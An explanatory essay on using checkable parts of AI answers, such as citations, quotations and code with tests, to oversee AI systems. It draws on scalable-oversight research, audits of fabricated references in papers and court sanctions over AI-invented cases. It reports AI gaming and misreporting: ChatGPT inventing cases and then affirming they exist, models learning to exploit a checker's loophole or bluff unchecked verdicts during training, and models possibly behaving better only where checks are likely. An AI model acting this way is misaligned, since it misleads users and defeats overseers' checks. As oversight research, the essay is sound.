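# Machine-Checkable Parts of AI Answers as a Means of Oversight

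## What a program can check in an AI's answer

A checkable fragment is a part of an AI system's answer that a computer program can test with little effort, either by looking it up in an outside record or by running it. The simplest example is a web link, which a program can open. Others are a DOI (the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for an article), a quotation, a piece of code that comes with a test, and the name of a court case. Checking case names matters because lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that AI systems invented. Most of what matters in a long answer is harder to test. A program can't look up whether a legal argument is sound or whether a literature review treats its field fairly, and a person who could judge may need days. This difficulty has led to interest in using the easy checks more widely, either as evidence of how far to trust the rest of an answer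 or as something to reward while training a model.

The wider problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that their overseers cannot fully check themselves. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated it with an office cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. The robot could ask people whether they have lost anything, but they don't have time to answer questions about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focused on the limits of people's ability rather than their time. They asked how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires.

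Researchers have proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Other proposals split a hard task into parts that are easier to evaluate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether these methods work for open-ended research tasks. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

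Starting from checkable fragments is a more modest approach, and some of the participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues came up with it themselves. They had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, too long to read in that time, with help from an unreliable AI assistant. One reported that the most reliable strategy was to ask the assistant for a quotation containing the answer and then check it against the story. Participants also found the assistant weakest on questions of interpretation, where a quotation is least useful for checking the answer.

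The approach requires checking an answer to take less effort than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example where this is true and essays as one where it may not be, since checking every statement can take longer than writing them. A textbook chapter by CeSIA treats easier checking as a precondition of scalable oversight in general. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that the rule holds only among problems that are already easy to check. For instance, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can verify that an arbitrary program will.

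Preparation can make an answer easier to check. Wei notes that an answer key makes a math problem quick to grade. Another forum post, *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, proposes that AI systems answer with exact quotations from primary sources, so that a simple checker can confirm the wording. A commenter replied that this works only where someone has already stated the fact explicitly, and the post's author agreed that this excludes most of what people want from language models.

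### Five checks on one paragraph

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, and the answer includes this paragraph:

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that participants who consulted an AI assistant "substantially outperform both the model alone and their own unaided performance."

Suppose an AI's answer quotes a paper, and a reference below the answer gives the paper's title, authors, year and identifier. A reader could ask whether the source exists, whether the details identify it correctly, whether the quoted words appear in it, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. Each question usually takes more work to answer than the one before. A program with access to the right records can answer the first three without help. Deciding whether the source supports the claim takes judgment, from a person or another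 language model, and finding out whether the claim is true often takes research.

An existence check tests only whether the cited work exists. The program searches for the title or identifier in an index of publications, such as Crossref or OpenAlex, and compares the result with the reference. The search finds nothing if the reference is fabricated, but also if the work is real and missing from the index. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that academic indexes do not cover US case law, so a failed search there does not show whether a court decision exists. In that study, database lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from those the databases do not cover. The checker in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) had a higher agreement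 rate, 75% against its own comparison labels, but it puts many references into an "unresolved" group that contains both real and invented works.

A program checks whether a reference matches a real paper by comparing their details, and someone has to decide how much mismatch to allow. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as fake unless its title, authors, identifier, venue and year are all consistent with the record. Under that rule, a reference to the real paper in the example would count as fake if it gave the wrong year. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or venue as a clerical error, and counts a reference as fabricated when it combines a real title with another work's authors. A program can apply either rule, but the measured rate of fabrication will depend on which one is chosen.

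A program that checks citations needs to match more than one detail. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers and found fabricated references built from real details. One gave the correct identifier for Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the end of the title. A program that tested only whether the identifier resolves would accept this reference.

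To check the quotation, the program needs to search the source's full text for the quoted words. The eleven words in the example do appear in the paper's abstract, but a crude search could still miss them because "and" is in italics and some text converters mark italics with asterisks. Removing such marks before searching solves that. Lack of access is a worse problem. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool for checking manuscripts, describes a typical paper as having 50 references, only 30 of which have full text to download.

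A support check tests whether a real source backs the claim attached to it. A reference that fails is a misgrounded citation. The example contains one, because it cites the experiment for the claim that "people make better decisions." The experiment covered two sets of multiple-choice questions, with results from four people on each. On the exam questions, they averaged 75% with the assistant and 57% without it, while the model's best score alone was 66%. Those figures support a claim about questions of that kind, but not about decisions in general.

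In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this error over-generalization, one of nine categories in their scheme. They gave eight language models 1,453 citations, each with the relevant passage from the source. On a scale where 100 is perfect and every category counts equally, the models averaged about 95 at telling correct citations from incorrect ones, but only 54 at naming the type of error. The higher score probably overstates their ability, because annotators created the incorrect citations through deliberate distortion instead of taking them from ordinary writing, and nearly half had a passage that didn't support them at all, which the models recognized easily.

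In practice, a checker must also find the relevant passage. For its 50-reference paper, *sciwrite-lint* makes about 800 calls to a language model and takes up to 30 minutes, mostly to check whether the sources support the claims. People also write misgrounded citations. A 2015 review by Jergas and Baethge, which Liu and colleagues cite, estimated that 25.4% of quotations in medical journals misreport their source to some degree.

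A claim can be false even when a source supports it. Even if the paper in the example had said that AI assistants improve decisions generally, other evidence points the other way. Bowman and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, who found that simple AI explanations made people trust the AI too much and made the human–AI team perform worse. Someone has to weigh such studies against each other. Code and formal proofs are partial exceptions because a program can run code and verify proofs, but it confirms only what the test or the formal statement covers.

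### False alarms, misses and samples

A checker raises a false alarm when it rejects something real, and it commits a miss when it passes something fake. (Papers differ on which of these they call a "false positive".) İlter documents both errors in a correction. The first version of that audit reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 survey papers, 939 in all, led nowhere. On re-examination, none of the 939 was a fabricated reference. The program had run identifiers together with the text that followed them and had mistaken fragments of tables for citations. It had also missed all 13 fabrications that the second audit found among 9,012 references. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the program had extracted no citations.

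Checking only a sample adds another source of error. Suppose an answer has 20 references, two of them fabricated, and a reader has time to check five. If the reader picks at random and checks perfectly, the chance of missing both fakes is 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 45%. Ten checks raise that to 76%. If only one reference is fabricated, five checks have a 25% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% takes 19 checks. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a model that fabricates often, but they can't reliably rule out occasional fabrication.

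If the checker has a false alarm rate of 8%, it will flag about 1.4 of the 18 real references in the list of 20. Even if it also catches both fakes, about two in five of its flags will be wrong. That share depends on the material as well as the checker, and it is much higher when fabrication is rare. On the 9,012 references in the corrected audit, 13 of which were fabricated, the same checker would raise about 720 false alarms. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that 8 of 75 citations its checker had classed as hallucinated were real. That 10.7% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false alarm rate, which is the number of wrongly flagged references divided by the number of real references checked.

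Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what random checks can establish. Their example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organizer lists all *J* requirements, then draws from the list at random and checks each drawn requirement against the records. If the schedule contains a conflict, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing it, whatever the model replies. A single failed check refutes the claim. Each passed check adds some evidence for it, and the organizer accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold fixed in advance. The bound depends on a complete list and random draws, and would no longer follow if the model could steer the organizer toward particular requirements.

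They also assume in their basic rule that the organizer checks correctly. If a checker with the 8% false alarm rate checks five references from an entirely genuine list, it will flag at least one of them 34% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. Someone should therefore confirm a flag by hand before rejecting an answer over it. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes in their full model, and note that every extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

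### Honesty probe and training signal

An overseer can also use the references as an honesty probe, which is a checkable question or fragment whose result serves as an estimate of how honest the model is elsewhere. This estimate assumes that the model produces its references and its reasoning in the same way. That may not hold if, for example, the model has a search tool for finding papers but nothing comparable for its arguments. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves no better where a check is likely.

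A second difficulty is the meaning of "honesty". An error is a false statement that the speaker may well believe, whereas a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around this distinction because measures of "truthfulness" often mix honesty with accuracy. A forum post announcing the benchmark reports that larger models do not necessarily become more honest. A fabricated reference shows that the model asserted something without grounds, but not that it knew the reference was false. Naboulsi explicitly declines to infer deception from fabrication.

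Showing that a model lied would require evidence of what it believes, and the tools for getting that evidence are weak. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated four lie detectors. Two were activation probes, simple classifiers that detect a property such as falsehood from a model's internal states. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On models specially trained as test cases, the two probes and a detector based on output probabilities were much less accurate. Only the fourth detector, a judge that read the model's written reasoning, remained accurate, partly because of how the researchers had verified the models' beliefs. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. A failed reference check is therefore better evidence that a model was careless with its sources than that it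 meant to mislead, though carelessness is reason enough to distrust an answer.

The other use of a checkable fragment is as a training signal, where developers reward the model for passing the check. They must assume that the reward improves more than the fragment, and that the checker stays reliable while the model adapts to it. They must also decide how to reward claims that no check can confirm. A test can show that a program has a bug but not that it is correct, and Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race* that rewarding an unchecked verdict of "correct" can teach a model to bluff. The two uses also interfere with each other. A model rewarded for citing references that exist may produce a list with no fabricated ones whether or not its honesty has changed, so the list becomes much less useful as a probe.

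The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the standard loop in *Checking the Checkers*. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0 without human grading, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running it against tests. The training algorithm, commonly GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing answers score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The algorithm scales these differences, then adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that question because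 every reward equals the average.

The danger is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that a higher reward means progress only when the checker judges correctness reliably.

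Some unreliable checkers do no serious harm, however. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their number. One model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still improved from 5% to 72% on a math test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In an arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% with a sound checker. Random errors mostly slow learning, but when a model can trigger a wrong acceptance at will, it learns to do so. An existence check has this flaw when developers use it to reward well-sourced answers. It accepts any real work, relevant or not, so a model could earn full reward by citing the same few famous papers for every claim.

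## Court filings with invented cases

Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, because the citation gives the case's name and the volume and page where it appears. The opposing side has a motive to check, and the judge can fine a lawyer who cites a case that does not exist. Because the fine falls on the person who signed the filing and not on the model that wrote it, court records are better evidence of whether people check AI output than of how models respond to checking. The records also show which errors the check catches and which it misses.

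### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine."

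The judge, Castel (2023), described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it gave a general answer that cited no cases. He then asked several times for cases that supported the argument, and "the chatbot complied by making them up." He put the results in a March 1 filing. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court. LoDuca read the filing for style but did not look at any of the cases.

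Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's points. The court also searched without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He filed copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had invented. The invented decisions had docket numbers and the names of real judges, but they made little sense. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cited itself as precedent, and *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* began as a claim over one man's death, became another man's claim that the airline had kept him off an overbooked flight, and stopped without a conclusion.

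A careful lookup would have exposed the invented cases. The citation for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, page 1339. That citation leads to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*, so a program that checked only whether the volume and page exist would have passed it. Another citation, to *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, used the name of a real Supreme Court decision, but the volume and page belonged to an unrelated case. A program that checked only the name would have passed that one. The invented *Varghese* opinion also cited several cases whose names and page numbers were both correct. One of these, *In re Rimstat*, concerns misconduct by lawyers, not the bankruptcy question.

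Schwartz checked whether *Varghese* existed by looking for its full text, could not find it, and relied on the case anyway. At the hearing he said he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. Some real cases are, but here that possibility gave him a reason to ignore a correct warning. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the reply that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked and whether he believed the answer. Asking ChatGPT was no substitute for looking the case up, because ChatGPT had invented it.

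In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Because the court had raised the matter itself, Castel could penalize them only if he found bad faith, and he noted that poor research alone would not have amounted to that. He relied heavily on what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning. LoDuca lied about a vacation to get more time, and Schwartz said he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, although it was the only source for his arguments. The invented cases alone showed only that the lawyers had been careless, so proving dishonesty required separate evidence of what they knew.

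The failed checks correctly indicated that the rest of this filing was unreliable too. Castel noted that only one of its real authorities fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other partly supported its point.

### Partial corrections and later penalties

Some lawyers have since responded to a failed check by fixing only what the check exposed. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had appeared to support. The court called this a coverup and found that it was not a correction, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and reviewed several orders. The case cost $110,204.38 over two orders, in December 2025 and March 2026.

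Something similar happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. After the defendants complained of fabricated quotations, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

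Both corrections would improve a filing's score on an automatic check without improving its argument, because an existence check skips a citation that has been removed and a quotation check skips text without quotation marks. Here people made the changes under threat of a penalty, but a model could learn to do the same if its training penalized fabricated references and ignored unsupported claims.

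The federal appeals courts have also begun to fine lawyers. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered the lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500. It found that she had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief, had not verified the result, and had not been forthcoming when the court asked about it. According to Legal Newsline, she first denied using AI and then said that she had used it only to clean up her prose. Her firm was appealing an earlier sanction for a poorly researched complaint. The judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had accepted responsibility.

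A month later the Sixth Circuit went further in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a set of appeals over an incident at a fireworks show in Tennessee. Two lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The court ordered each to pay $15,000, and both together to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double its costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court never expressly found that AI was responsible. The judges held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, however it was produced. One advantage of checking the citation itself is that nobody has to prove who or what invented it.

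*Whiting* also shows the limits of that check. The court complained that the briefs misrepresented the case record and cited real decisions for propositions "that they did not even discuss" (passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees*, 2026). Finding those errors required reading the decisions and the record.

Opposing lawyers have a motive to check a filing, but they may still not do it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 appeal in California, the opposing lawyers also missed the fakes.

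### What the main database counts

The best-known record of such cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court and tribunal decisions from around the world. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started it in April 2025 because he had found little data on the problem. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on invented or distorted material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

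Charlotin's three main categories of error are "fabricated" material, "false quotes," and "misrepresented" material, which is real but does not say what the filing claims. They correspond closely to the checks on existence, quotation and support. A smaller category, "outdated advice," covers reliance on decisions that a later court has overturned. Lawyers look for such decisions with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case.

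The number of decisions has grown quickly. MPR News (2025) gave the total as 206 in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 by late December, with around 90% of them written that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that it had reached 2,334 by November 2026. Vaquill's yearly figures cover only US entries that involve a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October 12.

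These figures do not show that AI-assisted filings have become less reliable. Suppose people submit 1,000 AI-assisted filings one year, 50 of them with invented cases, and 10,000 the next year, 200 of them with invented cases. The count quadruples, but the rate falls from 5% to 2%. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, but the number has probably risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey which found that 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

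The count also depends on how hard people look for cases. Judges and opposing lawyers now know about the problem, and Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Other trackers follow different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by counting suspected cases along with confirmed ones.

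The number of cases began to fall during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first 54 days of the fourth, a pace that would bring the fourth quarter to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem, given how few cases there are overall.

Part of the decline may come from delays in recording decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions for the years before 2026, but Bloomberg's total at the end of December 2025 was only 712. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, Charlotin has since added more than 200 older ones, and he will presumably find more from 2026 too. Those additions could erase the modest drop between the first and third quarters. They are less likely to explain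 all of the steeper drop in the fourth, though he has had the least time to find the newest decisions.

### Invented cases and misused real ones

If lawyers looked up every case name but still did not read the cases, filings would no longer cite invented cases but would still misuse real ones. Some judges believe the errors are already shifting this way. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's view in *Fletcher* that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law.

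The database offers little support for that so far. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type up to December 2025. In a copy of the database from January 2026, 47 of the 50 newest entries involve something fabricated. In a copy from May, 48 of the 50 newest entries have a recorded category, and 42 of these involve something fabricated. Entries with only false quotations, misrepresentation or outdated law rose from three to six, which could be chance.

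The database is also poorly suited to detecting such a shift. A search is enough to expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a filing misdescribes it. Misuse of real cases could become much more common before it showed up in these figures.

Of the 89 entries involving fabrication in the two copies, 36 (about 40%) also involve a false quotation or misrepresentation, so a failed existence check is a good reason to read a filing's remaining citations closely. The true share could be higher, since a judge who has found several invented cases may see no need to read the real ones. But the database contains almost no filings that passed the check, so we can't tell whether these problems are less common in them, and these data don't show that a filing which passes deserves less scrutiny.

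### Fabrications outside the case index

A search of published decisions can check only claims about those decisions, but a court filing also contains claims about statutes, contracts, testimony and earlier events in the same case. Charlotin therefore records whether each error concerns case law, a legal norm, a scholarly work, or an exhibit or submission. For one New York social security case from April 2026, Charlotin lists two fabrications, both under exhibits or submissions, and a program that looked up every case in that filing would have missed them.

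Some of these errors are still easy to check against a different record. In May 2025 an Israeli prosecutor opposed the return of a seized phone by citing a legal definition of an "institutional computer." The judge searched legal databases and the internet and found that the provision did not exist. A checker can catch an invented statute by searching an existing index. Testimony is harder to check because the record may be long and open only to the parties, and someone may have to read the transcript to find out whether a witness said something.

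Checking whether a cited source exists does not catch other errors, such as mistranslations. A landlord in Quebec used ChatGPT to translate real articles of the civil code, and the translation completely changed their meaning. He relied on it when he tried to repossess a property. The tribunal rejected his request but accepted that he had sincerely believed the translation.

Hicks, who writes for Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, describes a different check for each kind of error. The group's free Citation Lookup can detect an invented case, and a version for developers checks every citation in a document against a collection of more than 18 million. To catch a case that does not support the point, Hicks recommends reading it carefully. Catching an argument that harms the client requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

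Even the simple check of whether a cited case exists takes someone time. In *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises*, a small dispute in British Columbia in 2025, one party cited four cases that did not exist. The tribunal observed that a language model can produce long submissions quickly, while the other party needs much longer to find out which cases are real and what they say. It awarded the other party 500 Canadian dollars for the wasted time.

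When nobody takes the time to check citations, invented cases can end up in rulings. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia set aside a trial court's order and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and a judge in the matter as having relied on AI-generated errors. Two weeks earlier, a Quebec court had annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

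### Tools made for legal research

Schwartz used a general chatbot with no access to a legal database. Companies that sell legal research tools have since combined language models with retrieval, in which the software first searches a collection of real documents and then gives the results to the model. This should make invented cases rarer, because the model no longer has to produce citations from memory.

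Retrieval did not solve the problem in the first products. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The article counted both false answers and answers that cited a real source that did not support them, so these are not rates of invented cases. The products it tested are now several generations old.

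Lawyers had reason to expect accurate citations from legal AI tools. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a 2025 case in California, the court ordered the lawyers to explain one invented case and two misrepresented ones. They said they had used Lexis+ AI, which its maker had advertised as offering "hallucination-free legal citations."

The more recent evidence is mostly individual cases. In *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. The same month, a lawyer in California paid $2,500 over three fabricated cases after using a LexisNexis tool. Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name the tool, and for most of the others it is unknown. Of those 117, roughly 57 mention ChatGPT or a related model, and 30 to 40 mention a product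 made for lawyers. These counts don't establish which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, decided in California in May 2025, errors survived even though several tools and several lawyers were involved. The lawyers had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini to prepare an outline, which colleagues at two law firms turned into a brief without checking it. The special master, a private judge appointed to handle part of the case, pointed out two problems. The lawyers then filed a revised brief that still contained six AI-generated errors. He rejected all versions of the brief, ordered the firms to pay $31,100, and called it "scary" that the material had nearly entered a judicial order. The lawyers appear to have assumed that the two problems were the only ones, but two failures in a partial check should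 have prompted them to check everything.

The remaining errors in newer models may be different. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. They also gave up points their client did not need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases they cited were real, so checking that the cases existed would not have caught these errors.

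### Whether sanctions have changed behavior

*Mata* received wide publicity, and Castel chose his penalty partly to deter other lawyers. The number of such US decisions involving lawyers nevertheless rose in each of the next three years. AI use grew as well, so there might have been even more cases without the penalty, but it did not deter enough lawyers to stop the increase. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, noted that the problem had persisted despite special orders from judges, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

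Warning a lawyer personally does not always work either. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat an invented citation. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that he cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. At least one other lawyer was in trouble that week for ignoring a similar warning.

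The decline in 2026 could be a delayed effect of sanctions or, as Charlotin thinks, a result of better tools. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help distinguish the two explanations. Better tools should help both groups, while fines should mainly affect lawyers, because courts rarely fine people who represent themselves. Among the 50 newest entries in the May 2026 copy of the database, nine of the 18 involving lawyers list a sum of money, compared with none of the 28 involving people who represented themselves, most of whom received a warning. If fines were causing the decline, the lawyers' share of cases should be shrinking. It was 21 of 50 in the January copy and 18 of 50 in the May copy, too small a difference to settle the question.

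People without lawyers are also the larger group, accounting for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, compared with 587 for lawyers. Many have probably never heard of *Mata*, and they have no law license to lose. The threat of punishment is therefore unlikely to deter them, but a tool that looks up citations automatically could catch invented cases before they file.

The typical penalty for lawyers is modest. The median is $3,000 among entries that list an amount, and courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries. Judges have tied the size of the penalty to what a lawyer does after the error is discovered. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they first tried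 to correct the filing. This gives lawyers more reason to be honest after they are caught than to check their citations before they file.

Some courts have responded by requiring lawyers to check their citations. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited." In *Lnu* the Ninth Circuit ordered the lawyers' firm to certify its filings for two years. The Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule for all lawyers in its courts but decided against it. Lawyers in federal court already have a similar duty, because by signing a filing they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Castel used that rule to punish the lawyers in *Mata*. A separate certificate may remind a lawyer to look up the cases, but a court still has to check the citations to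 know whether the certificate is true.

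## Audits of references and links

Unlike a court filing, a scientific paper has no opposing lawyer with a reason to look up every reference, and its reviewers seldom do so. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 23 of 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. But public indexes list most scientific papers, so a program can check millions of references, and researchers can estimate how common invented ones are. Court records don't allow such an estimate because they contain only the cases that someone noticed.

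### Invented references in published papers

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, audited references in about 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The papers dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and contained 125.6 million references. The audit covered the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number the medical index PubMed assigns to each article it lists.

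For each reference, the program looked up the identifier's record and compared it with the details in the reference. It filtered the mismatches to avoid false alarms, first removing errors that came from reading the file. Then a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, set aside references that seemed to describe a real paper loosely. One paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID," which probably meant a real article with a longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated only if all four searches failed. If it found the work under a different identifier, it recorded an ordinary error.

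This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number as 4,406, but the letter gives 4,046. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and by early 2026 (the data cover seven weeks of that year) it had reached one in 277, roughly a tenfold increase since 2023. Many news reports instead give a twelvefold increase, which evidently refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from about four in 2023 to 51 in the last quarter of 2025.

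Three reviewers checked a masked sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, meaning that about nine in ten references it called fabricated really were. If that holds for all 4,046 flagged references, about 360 of them are real. The false alarm rate would still be very low, at fewer than four per million real references, because the program flagged only about one reference in 24,000. Such strict filters probably also miss some fabricated references, and the letter does not estimate how many.

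The audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, so it may have missed many more fakes. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so it is odd that any fake had one. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggested that publishers or PubMed Central attach identifiers automatically, by matching each reference to the closest article they can find. If so, the audit could catch only fakes that the software had matched to the wrong article. Any fake with no match would be among the 28.5 million references the audit left out, which the letter describes as mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed does not index.

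In a second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. They collected 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a one-in-ten sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. The first three are preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, and they mainly cover physics, mathematics and computing, biology, and the social sciences.

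Zhao and colleagues' program searched for each reference's title in two large indexes and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The program searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Because some real references fail any such search, they measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use and counted only the increase above it as fabricated. By August 2025 this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Their data end in August, so the total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year.

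Little of the difference comes from the larger audit covering more fields. Zhao and colleagues attribute 8,140 non-existent references to PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in three years. At about 51 references per paper, a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 non-existent references per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the *Lancet* figure for late 2025.

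Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in method. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if it carried an identifier and failed every search, so their total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues attributed the whole increase in unmatched references to AI, so their total would be too high if anything else, such as slower indexing of new papers, also made references harder to find after 2022. But they do have evidence that AI is a major cause, since fields and individual papers on arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references.

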